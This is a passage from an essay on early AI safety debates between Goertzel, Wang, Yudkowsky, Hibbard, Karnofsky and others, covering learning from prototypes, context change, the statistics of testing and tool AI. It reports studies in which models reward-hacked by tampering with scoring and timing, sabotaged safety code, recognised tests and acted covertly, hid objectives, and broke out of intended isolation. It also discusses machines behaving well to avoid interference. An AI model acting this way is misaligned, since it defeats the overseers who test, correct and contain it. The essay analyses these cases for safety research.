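The proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" therefore treat the statement to be proved as a separate part of the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls for three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm. This approach is more ambitious than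 what Yudkowsky described in 2013 because it includes the environment, so Goertzel's objection that the model may be wrong applies to it directly. It is most plausible for a limited task in a setting that engineers understand well, since an AGI that can act anywhere would need a model of nearly everything.

By 2026, AI systems were writing many proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. This weakens Goertzel's objection about the resources required, at least for finding proofs. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that nobody needs to understand or trust the program that finds a proof if a reliable checker verifies the proof. But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement people gave it. An AI could prove that a nursing robot will never press on a patient with more than a certain force, but the hospital would still have to decide what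 that force should be and whether the robot should lift the patient at all.

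## What early prototypes can and cannot teach about safety

Goertzel's four-step programme puts experiments on artificial toddlers and other early systems before any theory of their ethics. In his IEET essay, he admitted having no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would turn out if it began with a machine that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He suspected that the outcome depended on many features of the machine, and that theorists would identify them through years and decades of experiments with early systems.

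Experimenters would therefore have to find out which features of a weak machine predict the behaviour of a strong one. Suppose an artificial toddler shares its toys. It may care about the other children, want its teacher's praise, or have learned that sharing ends quarrels that interrupt its play. Its behaviour in the nursery would look the same in each case, but could differ greatly once it no longer needed the teacher. The programme works only if experimenters can identify the motive early, and if that motive still governs the machine after it becomes far more capable.

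### Raising a machine

Wang wanted early machines so that people could learn how to bring them up. In a 2012 debate with Muehlhauser, he called a system's intelligence "morally neutral" and said its morality would depend mostly on its upbringing, especially in its early years. He compared asking for a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He expected people to learn most of what they needed to know about machine education by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as many parents learn from their children, because he did not believe that anyone could prove a good theory of it in advance.

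One reader of the dialogue found this comparison alarming because, in the reader's view, people are terrible at educating children. The reader argued that many children grow up to be awful adults, even though humans have familiar drives and physical limits that an AGI would lack. Someone replied that children on average become average people, not Genghis Khan. Another comment was that people could control a machine's development far more than any parent can control a child's.

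That control is an advantage because experimenters can save a copy of a machine, change one lesson and repeat its education. But a child is born with a brain that evolved to respond to affection, example and disapproval, while the effect of the same lessons on a machine depends on its design. Education is therefore hard to separate from design, and Wang's own insistence on understanding a mind before educating it implies as much.

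Muehlhauser answered that much of the work did not have to wait for baby AGIs. He had compiled a list of open problems in AI safety, and most of them could be studied without knowing how to build an AGI. For example, telling a machine to do what humans want requires knowing what humans want, and philosophers and AI researchers could already work on that question.

Muehlhauser also questioned Wang's remark that higher safety can come only from more research on all related topics. He asked whether this applied to research that made the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier to humans. Wang replied that nobody had the evidence or arguments to ask other researchers to slow down for the sake of safety. Muehlhauser said he was not comparing AGI research to virus research in general, but his example shows that Wang's plan depends on containment. People can learn about safety from a dangerous thing only if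 it stays contained while they study it. A video game character is easy to contain, but a machine with the abilities that people most need to learn about would be harder.

### OpenCog as the intended prototype

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, turned the programme into advice for the OpenCog project. They thought nobody could guarantee a Friendly AGI, and aimed instead for systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". Four of their nine recommendations concern the machine itself. It should be able to learn ethics in several forms, receive teaching suited to its stage of development, have a stable hierarchy of goals, and go through early self-improvement slowly, with people closely involved. Three concern its surroundings: close links to the internet and its users, better ways for people with opposing views to agree on values,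 and a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes wrong. The other two are to develop AGI software and ethical theory together, and to start soon.

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of many kinds of information connected by weighted links. Goertzel and Pitt matched six types of memory in this design to six parts of ethical ability. The machine could judge a new situation by its resemblance to past episodes it remembered. Its store of skills would hold good habits, and its explicit knowledge would let it reason about unfamiliar cases with probabilistic logic. A mechanism like the brain's mirror neurons would alert it to other agents' emotional states. It would also learn when to notice ethical considerations and how to manage its own goals, including when an end justifies the means. Goertzel and Pitt thought a mature mind needed to balance all six.

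Human players were to teach the machine inside a shared game world. The teacher would reward or criticize a character's choices and explain why, and the machine would also watch how the teacher treated others. It would learn about sharing before abstract ideas about justice, which a beginner could repeat but not connect with anything it knew. At first, the machine's goal system would be biased towards seeking the teacher's approval.

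Goertzel and Pitt wanted to depart from human psychology in one respect, the handling of goals. People drop their goals, pursue several conflicting ones at once and often do not know what they are pursuing. OpenCog would have explicit top goals and derive subgoals from them, though part of its activity would remain spontaneous. Goertzel and Pitt warned that explicit goals would not guarantee its behavior, because other processes in the system might still make it act against them.

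The characters that existed in 2012 were much simpler than the ones planned. Their motivation was based on a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, which gave them "demands" such as maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and finding company. Goertzel and Pitt were mainly studying how these demands interacted and affected behaviour, and wrote that they were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". Four years after OpenCog received its seed funding, the second step of Goertzel's programme, the study of machine ethics, had barely started.

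OpenCog's developers later rebuilt it. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the new system as mostly rewritten from the ground up, with similar cognitive principles. Goertzel presented another paper on it, subtitled *A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI* (artificial superintelligence), at the 2025 AGI conference in Reykjavik. The ASI Alliance, a group that Goertzel heads, has also released Hyperon as a framework for outside developers. In the announcement, he cited as milestones much faster and more scalable versions of the AtomSpace and of the project's programming language, MeTTa, and said there was still work to do. IT Brief Australia reported that the framework is for experimentation and combines logic systems, evolutionary learning and neural networks.

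These are engineering achievements, and they leave the programme's main hypothesis untested. OpenCog's slow progress does not refute the idea of learning from prototypes, because nobody has run the experiment, but it does count against the timetable. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wrote that practical work on AGI was in no danger of outpacing work on its ethics, and they recommended starting early because the same ideas would develop more slowly on weaker computers. By the time OpenCog had a new platform, other developers had built general-purpose language models on a different principle, and most experiments on machine behaviour used those models.

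### The machine that wanted smiles

Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which Yudkowsky attacked with his example of microscopic smiles, also began with prototypes. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire this recogniser into more complex machines as their basic emotional values. Hibbard wanted these machines' primary emotion to be unconditional love for all humans. His plan lets people train and check the recogniser while the machine is harmless, but it depends on the recogniser remaining accurate when the machine is powerful.

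Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* explains why testing a prototype early might not help. Suppose the training examples include three smiles marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. A machine that has learned "smiling human" sorts them all correctly, and so does one that has learned "anything shaped like a smile". Later the machine is given new things, including galaxies and microscopic smiley faces, and the two concepts lead to different answers. The training examples cannot show which concept the machine learned, because they included no microscopic smiley faces.

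An enormous number of concepts fit any set of examples. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept sorts each of them into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a billion examples would reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a billion. A learner can therefore succeed only if it has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

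This calculation shows that a learner needs a bias, but it does not show that the bias will be wrong. It applies equally to learners that succeed, including every child who learns what a cat is from a few dozen cats. Yudkowsky also claimed that some categories have boundaries that depend on people's values, and that these are much harder to learn from examples. He mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal battle over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help a machine judge her case, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. People themselves had to work out what they thought when technology created such cases.

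In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself with his example of a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

The contradiction disappears if the intelligence that does the planning is separate from the recogniser, as it was in the 2001 design. The planner may correctly distinguish a microscopic smiley from a person. But the builders froze the recogniser when the machine was simple, so it may go on rewarding the planner for smileys. In the same way, a person can know that a drink contains no sugar and still enjoy its sweetness.

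Hibbard's 2004 design, in which the machine keeps learning from human agreement, deals with this version of the problem. When Yudkowsky debated him by email in June 2006, Hibbard disavowed hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He expected the machine to learn that a tiny smiley is not a human, because people clearly agree that it isn't. He also suggested counting dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the machine would have no incentive to kill miserable people, and averaging happiness, so that it would have no incentive to change the number of people. Yudkowsky called these refinements "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He thought a machine rewarded for human agreement might produce microscopic loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

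Hibbard's consensus would exclude the loudspeakers if the machine used it to decide what counts as agreement. But a consensus exists only for cases people have considered, and a powerful machine can reach cases they have not. Hibbard himself believed that nobody could prove a machine would remain friendly forever, and that making friendliness more likely was "about as good as it gets".

Yudkowsky had another objection that does not depend on misclassification. Suppose the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful enough, it can get far more smiles by wiring people's faces into position. A reader of *Magical Categories* added that the smiles available early on would be trivial compared to those available later. A machine that understood this would have a much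 stronger reason to behave well at first, because doing so would keep the programmers from interfering before it could escape their control.

OpenCog's initial goal of winning its teacher's approval has the same ambiguity. The teacher may approve because the machine behaved well or because it appeared to. Goertzel and Pitt's other five kinds of ethical learning would make the machine less dependent on approval, but they would still have to outweigh the goal of winning approval when they conflicted with it.

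### Context change

At the 2013 strategy meeting, whose transcript Open Philanthropy hosts, Yudkowsky called this problem "context change". A policy that works ten thousand times in simulation may still fail in the real world, because that is a different kind of trial. He expected the problem to be extreme for self-improving machines, since becoming superintelligent would change many things that had stayed constant while the machine was weak, including its abilities.

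Steinhardt and Amodei did not find his example of the smiling machine believable. Steinhardt called it "extraordinarily dysfunctional". To make people smile in the ordinary way, the machine would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy, and it seemed strange to Amodei that its programmers would combine this with such a brittle goal. Steinhardt also asked why the machine should fail at this change in particular, since the world changes all the time. Google might move its website to a new address, for example. Steinhardt argued that a system that relied on surface regularities would break long before it reached even subhuman intelligence, so any machine that became powerful would already be good at coping with change.

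Amodei suggested that an AI's own mistakes could protect people. Perhaps many of the AIs that might otherwise end the world would first be disabled by their mistakes about how the world works. In that case, there would be some correlation between whether an AI is safe and whether it works at all.

Yudkowsky replied that they were talking about the wrong kind of failure. The machine in his example "totally understood the difference" between happiness and a smile, and achieved its goal both before and after the change. Its programmers had misunderstood. As in his argument about damaged utility functions, he held that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values. He said that a machine has to work to be safe, but that working is not enough.

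This is a good answer to the argument from brittleness, because practice in a changing world selects for machines that can reach their goals under many conditions, and that ability helps a machine with a bad goal as much as one with a good goal. Steinhardt had partly seen this. He expected an AI that predicts people to form perhaps a thousand concepts about them, including one of what they actually want, but he agreed that this concept need not guide the AI's actions.

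Yudkowsky's answer also overlooks that, although nature does not correct bad values, people can if they notice them and the machine cannot stop them. In a laboratory, experimenters can correct every fault that shows in the machine's behaviour, and they can look for others by putting it into situations where different goals would lead to different actions. But they will miss any fault that stays hidden in every situation they can create.

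Amodei suggested that people might stay involved safely if an AI printed out its proposed steps, their expected results and what could follow, and received feedback on each. To limit its chances to manipulate anyone, its makers could restrict the number of rounds before they changed the design, or keep its stored internal state as small as possible. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help. He argued that if the AI designs an aircraft's wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest, whatever led it to manipulate people the first time will lead it to do so again. His objection is sound for a machine that works out the same plan from the same goal every time, but less convincing for manipulation that requires learning about a particular person over many conversations.

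Karnofsky took a position close to Goertzel's. He accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems behind Yudkowsky's questions, but thought they would have much better tools for solving them after AI had progressed. He thought the correct laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", rather than the existing one of pure theory.

Goertzel had already conceded a version of the context-change problem the year before, when he and Pitt argued against giving an AGI human-like motives. One of their reasons was that it would be hard to predict what would happen to those motives if the machine became more intelligent or received a different body. They suggested that a person who could outwit the rest of humanity might discard ethical behaviour in favour of personal wants. They gave this as a reason to prefer OpenCog's explicit goals, but offered no evidence that explicit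 goals would make the effects of greater intelligence easier to predict, and they had said that such goals might not control the system.

### What a thousand successful trials prove

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky said he trusted them for what they actually guaranteed. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel whose contents stayed the same produced no failures, he would "totally trust" that the next draw had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing.

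This figure needs some care. Suppose that a machine fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes all thousand is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 37 per cent, so a machine that bad would often pass. To find the usual 95 per cent upper bound, one asks how large *p* can be before a perfect record has only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003.

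The thousand successes therefore support an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, three times Yudkowsky's figure. His figure is right for a different calculation, the probability that the next trial will fail. Someone who starts out considering every failure rate equally likely should put that probability at 1/1002 after a thousand successes. This is an average over all the rates that might be true, while the bound is the highest rate that the record does not reasonably exclude.

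A failure rate of 0.3 per cent may be acceptable for a machine that recommends films, but it would allow three thousand failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to include the conditions that could cause the failure people worry about.

Suppose that 99 per cent of real uses resemble the trials and 1 per cent do not. The failure rate is at most 0.3 per cent in the familiar uses, but could be as high as 100 per cent in the unfamiliar ones, since nobody has tested them. The overall bound is therefore 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.3 per cent. Another million successful trials of the old kind would only lower it to about 1 per cent. If a machine gains new powers and permanently leaves its old circumstances, all its later uses are unfamiliar, and the earlier record sets no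 bound on their failure rate.

Testers can reduce this problem by sampling situations as well as runs. If they choose a hundred kinds of situation at random from a large collection, and the machine copes with every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of failing in another kind drawn from that collection is at most about 3 per cent. This puts in statistical terms Steinhardt's point that a machine can demonstrate robustness to change. However, the bound covers only situations that testers can create. They can invent new games, languages and employers for a machine, but they cannot easily give a weak machine superhuman powers and observe what it does with them.

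Yudkowsky accepted that testing has some use, but he did not believe it could give a superintelligence even a 90 per cent chance of working. He thought that the less people could see of an AI's internals, the more they had to judge it from the outside, by its record, and the more likely it was to fail in ways they did not foresee. Muehlhauser expected a safe design to combine statistical tests of some parts with proofs about others.

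### Tests of working systems

Both sides now have large language models to test. These models are general enough to write software, give advice and carry out long tasks. Although they differ from the systems Goertzel planned, researchers can study them much as he wanted to study his artificial toddlers.

One common fault is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster program. Instead, it found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. It also interfered with the measurement of its running time. On METR's broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 per cent. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated in 39 of 128,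 or about 30 per cent. METR attributed the difference to o3's ability to see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

An evaluator who had run only the broad set and treated the runs as independent could have calculated a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1.3 per cent on the rate of cheating. The rate in the other set was more than twenty times that. A change in what the model could see of the scoring was enough to make the bound useless, without superintelligence or self-modification. METR asked o3 ten times whether users would want this kind of cheating, and it answered "no" every time. A model's answers are weak evidence about its inner workings, but o3 could describe people's wishes correctly and still act against them, a combination much like the one Hibbard had considered contradictory.

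The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also cheated. In both cases, researchers caught the behaviour in systems too weak to do much harm with it. Goertzel's programme was meant to produce such discoveries. Experiments have also produced remedies, some of which would have been hard to derive from theory.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, Amodei's company. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat questions made it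 behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The model had apparently drawn a general lesson from doing something it treated as forbidden. The experiment supports Wang's belief that people will learn how to educate machines by trying. It also supports Yudkowsky's warning, because anyone who tested the model only in chats would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

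A test is much less informative if the machine can recognise it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group reached 92 per cent.

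Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test whether such recognition affects behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained o3 and a smaller model to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training and counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller model.

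These are large improvements, and they carried over to situations outside the training. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement. If it did, the trials differed from real use in a way that affected the models' behaviour, and more trials of the same kind would not have corrected the estimate of the improvement.

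This resembles the reader's comment about a machine that behaves well in childhood to avoid interference, but the evidence does not establish that motive. A model may behave better in a test because it has learned what good answers to such tests look like, without having any plan for afterwards. Both explanations create the same difficulty for anyone relying on the test result. But they predict different things about a more capable model, because only a model with a plan has a reason to get better at hiding.

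Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by examining the inside of a model, as Yudkowsky had wanted in 2013. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated judge that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find the hidden objective. The three with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective themselves, and one that arises naturally may be harder to find. But the experiment required a working model, which theorists in 2013 did not have.

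In one respect, language models have thus been better prototypes than Yudkowsky's side expected. They show dangerous kinds of behaviour while people can still study and often repair them, instead of appearing harmless until they are beyond control. But the repairs cover only faults that researchers found, under conditions they could create. To get evidence that the same methods would work on a machine far more capable than its testers, researchers would have to check whether what they learned from each generation of models correctly predicted how the next one behaved.

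The experiments also have to remain safe to run. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep isolated, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. A break-in is much smaller than the hard takeoff that would defeat Goertzel's plan, but it can also put people outside the laboratory at risk. Researchers therefore have to build containment for a stronger system before they can study it. To do so, they have to predict how it will behave from what they learned from weaker systems, which is the kind of prediction the experiment is supposed to test.

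## Whether safety work must come before, during or after the machine's design

Yudkowsky's side wanted to begin safety work long before there was a machine to test, which assumes that people can study the safety of AGI before anyone knows how AGI will work. Whether builders can add safety to a machine that they designed without it is a separate question. The participants often treated the two questions as one, but they can have different answers. Engineers can learn how smoke rises through a stairwell before an architect draws a particular tower, but it is very hard to add a second staircase to a finished tower. By contrast, designing a good seat belt required knowing what a car was like, but garages could fit seat belts to cars that had left the factory without them.

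### Studying safety without a design

In the 2008 comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg objected that work on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution before building a powerful AGI, and he doubted that a project working in this order could finish ahead of its rivals.

Unlike Legg's warning, Wang's does not allow for partial progress. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang wrote that people who could not yet build an AGI had "no chance" of finding out how to make one safe. He thought AGI designs differed too much for general conclusions. His own system, NARS, has to act with too little knowledge and too few resources, while AIXI has unlimited computing power. He said almost everything Muehlhauser had written about AIXI was hardly relevant to NARS or to most other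 AGI projects.

Karnofsky had expressed a similar doubt a year earlier, in a call that he and the investor Jaan Tallinn published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Tallinn wanted the Institute to develop safety tools, such as tripwires that would shut down an AGI if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before computers existed.

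The comparison with Facebook is a stronger argument against building safety tools early than against identifying problems early. Nobody in 1940 could have written Facebook's privacy settings, but a thoughtful person could have seen that a company carrying everyone's letters and photographs could misuse them, because that risk doesn't depend on how the company carries them.

Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he felt like a patient with a terminal disease. He argued that even if it was too early to build safety tools, doing nothing was much worse, and he compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was on the call, replied that the bomb might look very different from what they imagined, and that their attempts to defuse it might be what was most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may have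 no useful ideas for the bomb squad. The sceptics had the better argument on this point, because high stakes make any chance of helping more valuable but are not evidence that the chance exists.

Yudkowsky replied to Legg that "FAI problems are AGI problems", by which he meant the problems of designing a general AI, with many of the possible solutions ruled out as unstable. On this view, he was looking for an AGI design and rejecting candidates that would not keep their goals, rather than writing a theory of safety for somebody else to apply to a machine later.

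A later commenter extended this idea, arguing that a complete solution to Friendliness would already be an AGI. It would have to be detailed enough to hold down to the hardware, since an overflow error might raise the value the machine placed on cheesecake from a thousandth to 10⁵⁰. This answers part of Legg's objection, because Yudkowsky's work was supposed to end in a concrete design. But for most of that work, he would have had no concrete design to help him find what he had missed.

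Yudkowsky believed that idealised machines could guide the work in the meantime. At the 2013 strategy meeting, whose transcript Open Philanthropy hosts, he compared Friendly AI to a theorem-prover. He argued that programmers should know how an ideal theorem-prover would work with infinite computing power before trying to approximate one, because otherwise they don't know what they are approximating. Wang's objection to AIXI applies here too, since unlimited computing power removes the limits that he thought made a system intelligent. Whether the idealisation helps depends on the problem. People have to decide what a machine should pursue whether its power is limited or not, but an ideal machine never runs out of time halfway through a decision, so it can't show how a real machine should act when that happens.

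Most of the open problems on Muehlhauser's list did not require a finished design, and he told Wang that finding coherent preferences in what humans want would plausibly be useful for almost any AGI. In 2013 Steinhardt described existing research of this kind. A program infers an expert driver's goals by watching them drive, for example that smooth roads are good, slippery roads are bad at high speed, and leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky pointed out that the programmers had supplied the types of road. He would have been very impressed if the program had formed the concept of slipperiness by itself.

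AI companies later trained language models on people's judgements of which answers were better, so research on learning human preferences did prove useful for machines whose design nobody knew in 2012. This is evidence against Wang's "no chance" and fits Legg's weaker claim better. With his example of the smiling machine, Yudkowsky anticipated, in general terms, models that satisfy a measure of success without doing what people wanted. But one remedy for the wider misconduct that can follow is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. This remedy depends on how language models generalise from text, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found it without a language model to try it on.

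Another reason Karnofsky gave Tallinn for waiting was that by the time early safety research became relevant, someone would probably have built a narrow AI that could produce the same knowledge far more efficiently. Suppose twenty researchers work for thirty years, and a new tool then makes research a hundred times as fast. The same twenty people could repeat all their work in less than four months, so starting early would have saved only that much time.

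Tallinn replied that one could not assume such a tool would arrive first. In MIRI's summary of the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky added that AI might develop too fast to leave time to use the better tools, and that it was unclear whether an AI could be both extremely helpful with these problems and safe. Four months could matter a great deal in a hard takeoff. The researchers would also need a way to check the tool's answers, which might not get faster even if the tool sped up research.

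### Safety in the foundations or on top

At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He said the project would need to have worked with the right level of concern "from the ground up". He allowed that some technique might turn a powerful engine made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI, but he did not know of one and was not counting on it.

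Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a program's behaviour choose a different architecture from engineers who want to solve a problem with the least effort. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, which is nothing like what a safety engineer would choose.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a machine's development they can introduce it. Building it in from the start requires the least technical work but far more outreach, because researchers have to persuade the builders before they begin. Suppose that ten companies are equally likely to build the first AGI and that two agree to follow a safe design from the start. The design helps only if one of those two builds it first, which has a 20 per cent chance. If all ten would accept a method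 that they could add at the end, researchers would do better to look for that method as long as they had more than a 20 per cent chance of finding it in time. Yudkowsky's position makes sense if that chance is close to zero.

To test the positions, Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a hypothetical vision system into a Friendly AI. Google would release the system in ten or twenty years, and it would be about as good as the human visual cortex. It could fly a plane or guide a robot, but it would be a statistical system whose workings nobody could follow in detail.

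Yudkowsky first asked whether the vision system worked like a brain. Most of the human cortex may do roughly the same thing, so a brain-like vision system might be capable of much more than vision. Amodei said it was specialised. Since it would only form beliefs and make no decisions, Yudkowsky was then "basically happy" to include it, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood. He was more wary of a mass of mutating programs that sometimes broke out of their enclosure, even if Google released only a frozen copy. Amodei doubted that Google would build such a thing, if only because it was bad engineering. Yudkowsky agreed that hardly any modern algorithm fitted the description, except perhaps Eurisko, which had been his model for a seed AI.

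A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital might use this module and sometimes mistake one patient for another in dim light. Amodei expected an AI to be able to understand such a module and its limitations, so the robot could learn to check the patient's wristband. Yudkowsky could accept this too, since the mistake is a false belief and the wristband would reveal it. Steinhardt wanted a system in which no single part has final control, as in the brain. He said the rest of the brain keeps working if someone cuts a part out. All three could therefore use the opaque module.

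They differed over a machine made entirely of such parts. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky was imagining eighty modules put together like Lego, and at what level the builders had to start thinking about the machine's overall goals. Suppose a company has already joined eighty modules and trained the whole robot to complete as many deliveries as possible. If it then adds a module to look after the patients, the other eighty will still be trained to work together on deliveries, and may work around the new module as they would any obstacle. Yudkowsky thought that someone could reuse individual pieces of such a system in a Friendly AI (FAI), but probably could not "slide FAI on top" of the whole. A Friendly design would have places where the builders could use whatever parts they liked. So the builders can design the vision module without thinking about goals, but not the parts that choose the machine's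 actions or change its code.

Current language models lack the separation that made the vision module acceptable to him, because the same opaque network both describes the world and chooses what to do. Companies usually train the network to predict text first, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Much of the safety work therefore comes late in the machine's construction, although it changes the network itself rather than just adding a module.

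The results so far favour Steinhardt's scale over a strict rule that safety must come first. Late training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as when Apollo Research and OpenAI reduced o3's covert actions. But such training can miss part of what the network has learned. In Anthropic's experiment, a model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Yudkowsky's prediction concerned machines that rewrite themselves and become far more powerful. He said in 2013 that he was mostly comfortable with the algorithms of the day at their existing level of power, but would be much more worried if someone ran them on a computer the size of the moon.

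### Tool AI

In both parts of the argument, people mostly imagined an AGI that acts on the world to achieve its goals. Karnofsky (2012) challenged this assumption in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposing that a powerful AI could instead be a tool. He complained that the Institute had published almost nothing to explain why it could not. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, conceded that the Institute had not answered the point in clear writing.

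Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints a passage in which he called it far more intelligent than he was at planning routes. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post about his proposal, quotes his definitions of tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, including its likely intermediate results and the alternatives that also score well. If someone asks how to prevent human suffering, a tool might list both killing everyone and curing all diseases, and the user can reject the first plan.

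He had already sketched such a program in his 2011 emails to Tallinn:

1. Turn the user's request into a measure of success.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome by the measure and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action and its predicted consequences.

Karnofsky believed that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected programmers to run humans' method of prediction on better hardware. The program would not rewrite its own code or acquire more computers. He thought it could still do harm, because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, including control of the world, but he thought the Institute's research on Friendliness would not stop a malicious owner from using it.

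Tallinn worried most about the prediction step. A program that predicts better than any human might need more data or computing power to answer a hard question, and its makers would have to be sure that it could not acquire them itself. He also pointed out that someone could turn the tool into an agent by writing a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries out the answer. In his example, the master program queries the tool for which packets to send over the Internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

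Karnofsky replied that people do not connect software to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe. Tallinn eventually reduced the disagreement to whether three conditions would all hold: the first AGI would be a tool, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. He thought Karnofsky put the probability of all three at 99 per cent or more. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn's own estimate was below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent once he considered other evidence.

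If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7 per cent to give Karnofsky's total, but only about 46 per cent to give a total of 10 per cent. They are probably not independent, because a team careful enough to build a tool without side effects may also be careful in using it. Still, all three must be very likely to justify dismissing the Institute's research as useless. It is much easier to argue for studying tool AI, since that only requires that a tool might be safer than an agent.

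### Yudkowsky's reply

When a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* suggested that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, Yudkowsky disagreed and allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer. But he argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that it is hard to write a program that does only what we mean by it.

In a longer reply in 2012, Yudkowsky argued that the program Karnofsky described could not examine every possible action, because there are far too many. It would need a planner that finds good actions without looking at most of them, and the plan it found would depend on how the planner worked as well as on what the user wanted. Running human prediction methods on faster hardware would not be enough either. Computer scientists needed decades of mathematics and programming to show that any Rubik's Cube position can be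 solved in at most twenty moves, and a tool that beats people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs.

The reporting step has similar difficulties. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason may be a tree of billions of possible games. If the programmers reward the tool for plans that people understand or predictions that come true, it can go wrong in new ways. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool, which only answers questions, replies that the patient will soon die and nothing can be done. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

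Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. This is convincing for the problems they share, such as understanding what the user wants. But a tool gives people a chance to notice a bad plan before anyone acts on it, and he did not show that this chance is worthless.

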